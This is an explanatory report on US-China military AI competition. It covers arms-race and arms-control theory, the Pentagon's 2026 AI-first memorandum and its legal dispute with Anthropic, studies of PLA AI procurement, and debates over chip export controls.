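# Military AI competition between the United States and China, and whether arms control can contain it

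## What military AI, arms races and arms control are

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from managing logistics and reading satellite images to choosing targets and controlling weapons. The United States and China are both building it into their forces, and each cites the other as a reason to hurry. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that "speed wins". Whether this contest is an arms race, and whether arms control could contain it, depends partly on facts and partly on what those terms mean.

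### Five uses of military AI

Intelligence analysis is the most ordinary use of military AI. Satellites, drones and intercepted signals produce more material than analysts can review, so software sorts it. For example, a program might compare this morning's picture of a harbour with last week's and mark any ships that have left.

A decision-support system also suggests targets or courses of action to a human commander. The Pentagon's plan for linking its sensors and commanders, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, covers both uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the plan's three pillars as "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mainly in the second, where software analyses reports so that the commander can decide faster. Defence contractors have also built tools that assign tasks to drones and propose "kill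 chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Arbel and Tokson cite Ukraine and Russia, which both deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Decision-support systems, which suggest targets for a person to approve, can differ little from autonomous weapons in practice. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each suggestion on a long list is formally in charge but may not be in practice. Governments say they want human control, meaning that a person makes or can stop the decision to use force, but they disagree on how much this requires.

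In cyber operations, AI looks for flaws in an opponent's networks, breaks in through them, or defends against such attacks. For example, a program might break into the computers that schedule an enemy's supply trains. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI will probably be adopted fastest and most dangerously in cyber operations, because logistics do not slow a cyberattack the way they slow an army.

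Finally, AI can support nuclear command as part of the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Software that judges whether a dot on a radar screen is a missile would count, even if it has no control over a launch. One of the five lines of effort in the Pentagon's joint command plan connects nuclear command and communications to the wider network.

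### Why AI is not like a missile

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it is a general-purpose technology. Software that recognises parcels in a warehouse is closely related to software that recognises tanks. Two governments can agree to scrap a class of missile, which has a single purpose, but they cannot sensibly agree to scrap AI. Any limit therefore has to apply to a particular application or to the few most powerful systems.

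Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, describe further differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments developed nuclear weapons, whereas competing private companies are developing AI. Nuclear weapons changed over decades, while AI can change before diplomats finish a round of talks. Fujimoto and Benz also contrast the large industrial plants needed to build a bomb with AI that advances in "small laboratories and computing clusters". This contrast is less convincing, because training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes chips, power and capital on an industrial scale.

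A finished AI system is a file that people can copy and its makers can change with a software update. If a drone needs its operator's approval to fire, an update can remove that requirement without changing how the drone looks from outside. This makes it harder to verify that the other party is keeping an agreement. Cold War verification relied on things that experts could photograph or measure. Inspectors could even tell a banned missile from a similar permitted one by measuring its neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent measurement for AI.

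### When a military build-up is an arms race

*Arms Races*, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), gives a classic definition of an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions that results from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". The increase can be in quantity or quality. Many build-ups do not meet this definition. Huntington did not count the expansion of the United States navy in the 1880s and 1890s, for example, because the reasons for it apparently had nothing to do with any other power. He also rejected the idea of a "general" arms race among many countries, which he thought was either no race at all or several two-sided races added together.

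The strategist Colin Gray offered a similar definition in 1971. In his account, the parties to an arms race see each other as adversaries, build up or improve their arms rapidly, and shape their forces in light of what the other has done and may do. Scholars have drawn three tests from such definitions for telling a race from ordinary modernisation: abnormal growth, mutual reaction and a specific rivalry.

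According to Scharre, Michael Wallace in 1979 treated increases in military spending of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as normal, and rates above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25, as signs of an arms race. Scharre concluded in 2021 that military AI did not meet this test. An outside estimate had put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is now dated, but in the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre still puts the share at only about 1 per cent and prefers to speak of an "adoption competition". However, at 0.7 per cent of the budget, AI spending could double in a year and raise the total by less than one per cent, so a test made for battleships and missiles would hardly detect an AI race if there were one.

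It is hard to show that two countries are arming in response to each other, because governments also buy weapons to please industries, regions and their own armed services. Gray conceded in *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971) that it is extremely difficult to separate decisions aimed at a rival from decisions made for domestic reasons. By 1982 he was more doubtful, and suggested in *Understanding the Arms Race* that the whole concept might be "mainly metaphor". He argued that Soviet forces followed a five-year planning cycle and their own doctrine, and that they responded to the overall level of American spending and to the tactical details of particular weapons, but much less to each major American programme. Gray was a critic of the arms talks of the 1970s, and he admitted that American understanding of the subject was rudimentary. But his warning also applies to the United States and China,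 because two countries can arm at the same time and constantly talk about each other without one side's programmes causing the other's.

The rivalry test is the easiest to meet. Wallace required states of roughly comparable capability whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, and Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet this test.

Whether the United States and China are in a military AI arms race therefore depends on the definition. By Wallace's definition, military AI was not an arms race in 2020. Huntington's requires only a rise in quality, so the two countries could be racing even if neither's budget changed much. The political scientist Barry Buzan, whose work Andrew Tan's *The Arms Race in Asia* (2013) summarises, placed arms racing at one end of a spectrum and routine upkeep of forces at the other. AI very clearly illustrates his warning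 that rapid technical change blurs the boundary between them, since states then have to keep replacing their equipment just to stay level.

Arms races do not always lead to war. Huntington listed thirteen since 1840. By 1987, when the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay, twelve were over. Five had ended in war, three had ended in arms-control agreements, and four had petered out. Huntington thought races in quality were safer than races in quantity.

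### The security dilemma and escalation

Many scholars who dislike the term "arms race" accept "security dilemma". *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gave the idea its standard form: many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Private individuals can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also seize German colonies and strangle German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain concluded that it could only be meant for attack. Jervis thought the British were half right about that, and real cases are seldom pure misunderstandings.

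Scharre sees the same trap in the speed of military AI. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, once asked what the United States would do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, "even if they're bad". The obvious response is to automate as well. If both sides do this, their leaders have less control over their forces and neither side gains an advantage. Scharre also cites a caution from the political scientist Charles Glaser that making a rival less secure may deter aggression, and is a problem only because of how the rival responds.

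Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on how much a state would suffer if a rival cheated. Unless a state could survive being cheated, it will arm at the first ambiguous sign rather than wait to see what its rival does. Arguments about AI therefore often concern how long a lead lasts. If a few months' advantage could be decisive, restraint looks reckless. Arbel and Tokson believe that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for such a short lead to be decisive, and that talk of a race helps create the dilemma it describes.

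Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* compares two rival explanations of how wars begin, one based on spiraling mutual fear and the other on a failure to deter. Jervis writes that threats and insecurity may have produced the war of 1914, but that Britain's conciliation of Germany in the 1930s produced the war of 1939. Reassurance helps both China and the United States if they mainly fear each other, but it may invite an attack if one of them means to overturn the existing order by force. Much of the disagreement over military AI is about which explanation fits the two countries.

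Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to nuclear use. Leaders may choose it, or they may lose control of it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as Jervis recounts, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, and the incident convinced President Kennedy that the situation had become too dangerous to continue. Scharre uses the stock market to illustrate how automated systems could lead to a similar loss of control, since automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes". Exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but two opposing armies have no regulator to impose such a halt.

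### What arms control means

Arms control is agreed restraint between possible enemies on the making, fielding or use of weapons. This meaning, which theorists worked out around 1960, is wider than the everyday one of a treaty that cuts weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Jervis quotes, that its essential feature is "the recognition of the common interest" between potential enemies in their military affairs. Its aims, in their account, are to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for.

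Arms control does not have to mean fewer weapons. Schelling (1961), in *The Future of Arms Control*, doubted that armaments would necessarily fall, and Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, notes that an agreement could even allow more of some weapon if that made a crisis safer. This separates arms control from disarmament, whose supporters treat weapons as the cause of conflict. Arms control also does not require a treaty, inspectors and penalties. Larsen counts informal and even unilateral steps as arms control, provided that a state declares them and intends them as cooperation.

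Restraint can apply to a weapon's research, development, production, fielding or use (Scharre and Lamberth, CNAS, 2022). For military AI, it is more helpful to ask exactly what the parties give up than which stage the restraint applies to. The examples below are illustrations and may not match any existing agreement.

| Kind of agreement | What the parties accept | What it could mean for military AI |
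|---|---|---|
| Limit on numbers | A ceiling on how many they have | No more than a set number of armed drone boats |
| Limit on types | None of a certain kind | No weapons that pick out human targets by themselves |
| Limit on use | They may own it but not use it in certain ways | Only a person may order a nuclear launch |
| Limit on behaviour | Rules on where forces go and how ready they stand | Autonomous aircraft keep a set distance from the other side's ships |
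| Confidence-building measure | Information or contact, with no limit on weapons | A hotline for accidents, or notice before a large test |

Numerical ceilings, the form of arms control most people picture, suit AI worst because nobody can usefully count copies of a program. Rules on behaviour have the advantage that the other side can see whether they are followed. For example, a ship's crew can see an aircraft that comes too close. A confidence-building measure is an agreed step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side builds. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and see confidence-building measures as the tool available in the meantime.

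The theory has had critics from the start. Schelling and Halperin assumed that the superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology", so that adjusting the technology would reduce the danger. Gray argued the reverse, that political rivalry drives the weapons, so talks that ignore it achieve little. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds a tension within Schelling's own work between states' desire to be safe from war and their desire to get their way. In July 1961, the year Schelling and Halperin's book came out, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling advised planning for a nuclear "war of nerve" over Berlin, with detonations meant as messages. Gavin doubts that Cold War ideas apply directly to the United States and China.

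### Where opinion divides

Some in Washington want the United States to win the competition and refuse limits on it. They argue that a great power needs its own cutting-edge AI, a premise that Michaela Dodge and a co-author also state in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control*. Others hold that racing endangers both countries. Among those who favour agreements, some would begin with accidents and human control, some want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and some would limit the most capable AI itself, whether or not the military uses it. China's government and strategists have their own positions.

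Three questions of fact underlie these views. The first is whether AI makes a crisis between the two countries more likely to escalate. If it does not, there is much less to control. The second is whether either side could verify that the other was keeping to a limit, when the limit may apply to a computer file. The third is whether rivals keep such agreements once doing so becomes inconvenient.

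## What the two militaries are building and how they compare

More is publicly known about the American programme than the Chinese one. The Pentagon publishes its AI strategy, and its dispute with a supplier is being heard in open court. Outsiders know China's programme mainly through procurement notices, military writings, parades and the Pentagon's reports. Neither government publishes a list of the AI systems its forces use.

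### The American strategy of January 2026

The main American document is a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. Pete Hegseth signed it on 9 January, and his phrase "speed wins" comes from it. He orders the armed forces to become "AI-first", which means redesigning their planning and fighting around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. The work starts with seven "pace-setting projects".

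| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Builds AI simulations that feed into the development of new systems and into operations |
| Open Arsenal | Turns technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
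| Project Grant | Replaces "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Gives commercial AI models to three million soldiers and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Develops AI agents for office work |

Agent Network bears most directly on human control, because Hegseth wants it to cover everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It is hard to tell from the one-sentence description of Project Grant what it would do in practice. Each of the seven projects has a single leader who reports monthly, and Hegseth gave them six months to show their intended users something that works. GenAI.mil was already running. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), the Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models, to mixed reviews, and planned to add Grok, from Elon Musk's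 company xAI, early in 2026.

Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting and hiring. He also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Thirty days is very little time to learn how a new model fails, particularly if another arrives the following month.

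These orders rest on a judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that an AI system does what its makers and users intend, though the memorandum does not define the word. The judgement is much easier to defend for software that fills in travel forms, where a mistake wastes a few hours, than for software that proposes targets, but Hegseth does not distinguish between the two.

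The memorandum, which refers to further projects in a classified annex, reveals more about the Pentagon's plans than about its current capabilities. But Hegseth tied the orders to funding, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now risk a budget review. The Department of the Navy has published its own strategy for an "AI-first" fleet.

### The rule on autonomous weapons

The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. It does require realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new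 autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised guns and missiles that defend a ship against incoming fire, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

Two of the fastest-spreading uses of AI fall outside the directive. It covers weapons, so software that only suggests targets to an officer is not subject to its review, and it also excludes cyber operations.

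Hegseth's memorandum does not change the directive's text but could weaken its effect. It requires the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. Read literally, the new board's power to waive "non-statutory requirements" would also cover the directive's reviews, because the directive is departmental policy and not law. A secretary can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The directive is therefore a weak basis for reassuring China, whatever its merits as a rule for American officers.

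### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memorandum also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications, and gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Within weeks, this led to a public dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the military had used Claude since 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

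On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, he said that if it refused, the Pentagon might either use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security or declare it a "supply chain risk". It is hard to reconcile calling a company essential with calling it a risk. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump and Hegseth then designated it a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

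The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, so the dispute was mostly about who decides how Claude is used. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Amodei said he worried that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The disagreement also mattered in practice. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so a contract for any lawful use would allow them.

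The courts have split. In August a federal judge in California, who called the government's record "slim", ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a separate designation under a different statute. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing work the department considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,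 expects the court to agree because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A supplier's terms were one of the few limits on American military AI that came from outside the government. Whoever wins, the Pentagon no longer wants to buy AI on such terms.

### What is known about Iran and Venezuela

The American military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran and that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026). This establishes little more than that AI had some part in the campaign. Assessing human control would require knowing how many targets the software suggested, how long officers spent on each, and how often they rejected one.

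In April, the appeals court declined to suspend Anthropic's designation, saying it did not want judges to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. The military evidently could not replace the model immediately, but neither fact establishes what Claude did in Iran. There seems to be no comparable official confirmation for the 2026 operation in Venezuela, so claims about what AI contributed there are best treated as unproven.

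### How the PLA expects to use AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide their modernisation into three stages. Mechanization gave them modern machines, "informatization" connects those machines through networks and data, and "intelligentization" builds AI into the whole system. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the PLA is working on the last two at once.

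The PLA wants to use AI for "system destruction warfare", which aims to beat a modern military by paralysing it with strikes on the points that hold it together, such as sensors, communications and command posts. An aircraft carrier that cannot receive data or orders is far less dangerous, even if it is undamaged. The PLA's "core operational concept" for doing this is "multi-domain precision warfare". AI helps to find the weak points in an opponent's system, and forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace then strike them. This is quite similar to the American plan for linking sensors and commanders, and both militaries are betting that the side that turns data into decisions faster will win.

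The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, concludes from the PLA's goals that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. That doesn't mean China has decided to fight one, and the report comes from the military that would have to fight such a war and that asks Congress for money to prepare for it. The report's claims about AI are more modest. It says that China kept investing in AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns in 2024, and that the PLA has tried to apply lessons from autonomous systems in Ukraine to its forces and training.

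China displayed some of its hardware in Beijing on 3 September 2025, at the parade for the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War. It included jet-powered drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, very large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. A parade can show that an airframe or hull exists, but not the abilities that matter most for military AI, such as whether the submarine can navigate on its own or the drone can tell a tanker from a destroyer.

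### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The richest public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from the requests for bids that the PLA, like other armies, posts. Probasco and colleagues collected requests from January 2023 to December 2024 and used keywords and a language model to identify more than 9,000 related to AI. The model translated these, and the researchers read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most robotics and autonomous vehicles for later work.

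Many of the Chinese requests are for decision-support systems. Some would scan news, social media and business data to predict social unrest or political tensions abroad. One would control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, about twice the width of the Taiwan Strait. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps, the last of which is assessing the damage. Most of the Chinese requests concern the first three, which are finding a target, fixing its position and tracking it. A person could still decide whether to fire, but a track good enough to guide a missile is also most of what an autonomous weapon needs.

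The PLA is paying particular attention to the sea, where American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. It has asked for software that recognises submarines from sonar data and helps torpedoes home in on them. It has also asked for models of ocean noise, temperature and salinity. These models are partly oceanographic work, but they also help with finding submarines, because water conditions change how sound travels and software needs a baseline of normal conditions to detect anything unusual. Probasco and colleagues assume a military purpose because the PLA is the customer, which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

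In other requests, the PLA wants to calculate satellites' orbits more precisely, work out which way satellites are facing, watch those in high orbits from lower ones, and interfere with their signals. This evidence is weaker because the requests are short, the Chinese word for "target" can mean an object under observation, and some of the "algorithms" may use ordinary orbital mechanics rather than AI.

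Other requests concern the "cognitive domain", the PLA's term for the beliefs and emotions of opponents and populations. One describes a library of fake samples, built from material in at least ten languages, that operators could use to swap faces and synthesise voices in video. Another covers portable deepfake equipment for Tibet.

Most of the contracts are small, and many give the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many prototypes without expecting each to succeed. Their reading fits the numbers, and it means that a long list of requests may produce few working systems. The study does not show whether the products were delivered, whether they worked or whether any unit uses them. It leaves out classified projects, and its definition of AI is broad enough to include virtual-reality equipment and data storage. The researchers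 did not count requests by purpose, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so the emphasis on submarines is their impression of the material. The findings are hard to check because the documents are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually. Still, the notices are better evidence of the PLA's intentions than speeches about intelligentization, because the PLA wrote them for engineers who had to build something to specification.

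### Who builds it

An earlier CSET study of who wins the contracts, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. The 2,090 awards with a listed price totalled $535.5 million, a tiny part of Chinese military spending, and averaged roughly $256,000 each. The number of awards rose by about 20 per cent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

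China's government has long wanted its armed forces to draw on civilian industry, a policy it calls military-civil fusion. The awards suggest that this is partly happening. Among the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned firms or the research institutions, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. But eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned firms or institutes with established defence ties, led by China Electronics Technology Group. McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own reports of their ownership, and they expect that many of the apparently private ones have informal ties to the state. Many of the PLA's requests are open only to bidders with at least three years in business, which excludes the newest firms.

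The two governments thus face opposite problems with their suppliers. The Pentagon depends on a few powerful companies, one of which took it to court, while the PLA must turn prototypes from hundreds of small companies into equipment that works together.

### Comparing the two

The evidence for both countries consists largely of plans: a secretary's orders in the United States and the army's procurement requests in China. Comparing them therefore reveals more about the advantages each country could use than about what its forces can do today.

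The United States leads in frontier models, though the Pentagon judged that Chinese models narrowed the gap in 2024. Probasco and colleagues still described China as trailing in early 2026. It is less clear how much this lead helps in war. The Pentagon is removing one of the leading American model families from its systems, while the PLA can use American models indirectly. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. The PLA has also asked for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and for American-designed chips, which is one reason export controls are contested. Much military AI also does not use frontier models. A program that recognises the sound of a particular submarine, for example, depends more on good recordings than on skill with language.

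China probably has the advantage in drones and manufacturing. Chinese firms make most of the world's small civilian drones, and CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) cites a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does. The Pentagon is trying to catch up. In February 2026 it launched Drone Dominance, a programme to field cheap attack drones in large numbers, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *五角大楼承认中国有可能在科技竞赛中超越美国* (2026). However, a large civilian drone industry does not guarantee a large stock of military drones, and it is even harder to tell from public sources how well either side's drones work once an enemy jams their radio links.

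The United States has far more combat experience. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and Chinese officers use the phrase "peace disease" for what a long peace does to an army. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle. American forces have now used AI in a war, but they have not fought an opponent with a navy, missiles and satellites like China's. Tools that worked against Iran might not work against a military that has spent years studying how to blind them.

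In his memorandum, Hegseth counts "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations among America's main advantages, and no other military has anything similar. But much of it comes from wars against insurgents, and images of pickup trucks in a desert are of limited use for finding warships in the western Pacific. The Pentagon has also struggled to use this data. Hegseth had to order compliance with data rules from 2021, and warned that the advantage is "meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it". The PLA has less data from war, but its requests show that it is gathering the kind it would need near its own coast, such as shipping patterns, seabed maps and underwater noise.

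Officer quality is the hardest of these to measure, and most of the evidence concerns only the PLA. According to Probasco and colleagues, PLA leaders distrust their officers' judgement and hope that decision-support systems will make up for it. Purges may have made the problem worse. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, lists the widespread removal of generals and admirals among the Pentagon report's main revelations. Software could help an inexperienced commander notice something he would otherwise overlook, but it could equally leave him dependent on advice he lacks the experience to question. An army that buys such systems because it doubts its officers will also have fewer people who can tell when the software is wrong.

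## The case for winning the competition and refusing arms control

One American response to this comparison is to extend the lead in chips and frontier models as far as possible and sign nothing that might limit it. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They believe that China would ignore limits on AI while the United States obeyed them, and that Washington's control over advanced chips is a better tool. They disclose that Claude largely wrote their section on the state of AI, which includes much of their argument about inspections and chips.

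### Gray's argument that arms control must fail

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants to revise an international order that favours the United States, and that AI gives each country more power to get its way. In their view, the competition over AI results from this political conflict, so an agreement about the technology would leave the conflict unresolved.

They take this idea from Colin Gray, a critic of Cold War arms talks, and his article "The Arms Race Is About Politics" (winter 1972–73). His later book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* turned the idea into a paradox. The hostility that makes states need arms limits also keeps them from accepting any that matter, while friendly states can easily agree on limits but do not need them. By this reasoning, two enemies will sign a treaty only if it restricts neither of them much.

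Dodge and Hochberg therefore criticise Washington as well as Beijing. They complain that the White House's 2025 AI plan mentions China only twice, and they see no substance in the 2026 National Defense Strategy's claim that "a decent peace" acceptable to China is possible. They argue that the Chinese Communist Party will decide whether American attempts to deter China succeed.

Gray's paradox is most convincing for limits that would reduce one side's power, and less so where both sides would lose from the same event, such as a war started by a software fault. Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary director, makes this exception in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026). He calls broad AI treaties unwise and unlikely to succeed, but thinks the two countries may still cooperate to keep AI from triggering a war by accident.

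### AI as an industry

Arms control has traditionally counted weapons and capped their number. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI this way, because AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on a country's industry. In a single day, one model could help a lawyer with a brief, a criminal with fraudulent emails and a biologist with a new protein, and there would be "no inspectable change in inventory". Countries compete over chips, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors could not usefully check or cap any of them.

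Ferguson adds that inspection would be dangerous. Each government protects its own AI systems while spending heavily to break into the other's, so an inspector with access to a data centre would be well placed to spy. He also points out that drone designs, chips and downloadable models are already spread around the world and easy to hide.

Dodge and Hochberg fear that an agreement could even spread the technology it was meant to control. In 1953 President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech offered other countries nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg expect a similar result from the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in July 2025, which they see as a way for China to obtain technology and slow the leader while appearing to be a responsible rule-maker.

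The claim that nobody can cap computing power fits poorly with the export controls that supporters of denial favor. Those controls rely on counting chips, and the newest American rule sets a numerical threshold for the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Supporters can answer that export controls do not need China's consent and still slow China down when enforcement is imperfect, whereas an imperfectly enforced treaty restrains only the side that obeys it. This is a good reason to prefer controls to a treaty, but those who give it must accept that governments can count at least some of the relevant computing power.

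### Who would cheat and who would gain

Dodge and Hochberg expect a closed society to break an AI agreement that an open society would keep. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, but the Chinese Communist Party stands above China's courts and could exempt its own projects. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War, although the Soviet Union also kept some agreements. They add that a cheater keeps learning about a forbidden technology while the honest party stops studying it.

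American law would probably make secret cheating harder, but it does not make the United States a fully reliable partner. Ferguson notes that the first Trump administration abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Leaving a deal openly is different from cheating on it, but either could leave China exposed.

They also argue that China wants limits because it is behind in both general-purpose models and the hardware to run them. If both countries agree to slow down and China secretly does not, it catches up. Even if neither country cheats, China could gain, depending on the kind of limit. A cap on model capability would let China catch up, because the United States would have to stop at the cap while China kept advancing towards it. A freeze on the number of advanced chips each country owns would preserve the American lead. The argument is therefore a better reason to be careful about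 which limits to accept than to reject them all.

### Denying China computing power

Instead of an agreement, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible while denying China the means to keep up. They would apply strict controls against China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, covering chips, chip-making tools, cloud services, software, intellectual property and the movement of skilled people. American allies would have to help, because the supply chain runs through their territory. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using Dutch machines that print the finest circuits.

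David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, also advocates denial. He says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main chip designer, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and expanded the restrictions over the next two years. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

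That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, the best chip of its previous generation. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, began to consider such sales case by case instead of refusing nearly all of them. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers and that buyers had screening procedures. The Institute for Progress (2026), the think tank whose estimate Feith cites, calculated that the change could allow exports of up to a million chips, which would give Chinese AI companies about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in the year. The H200 was still very useful. The institute also found that in December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation.

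The license figures became public on 19 November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records date from May and mark these sales "Approved, not shipped".

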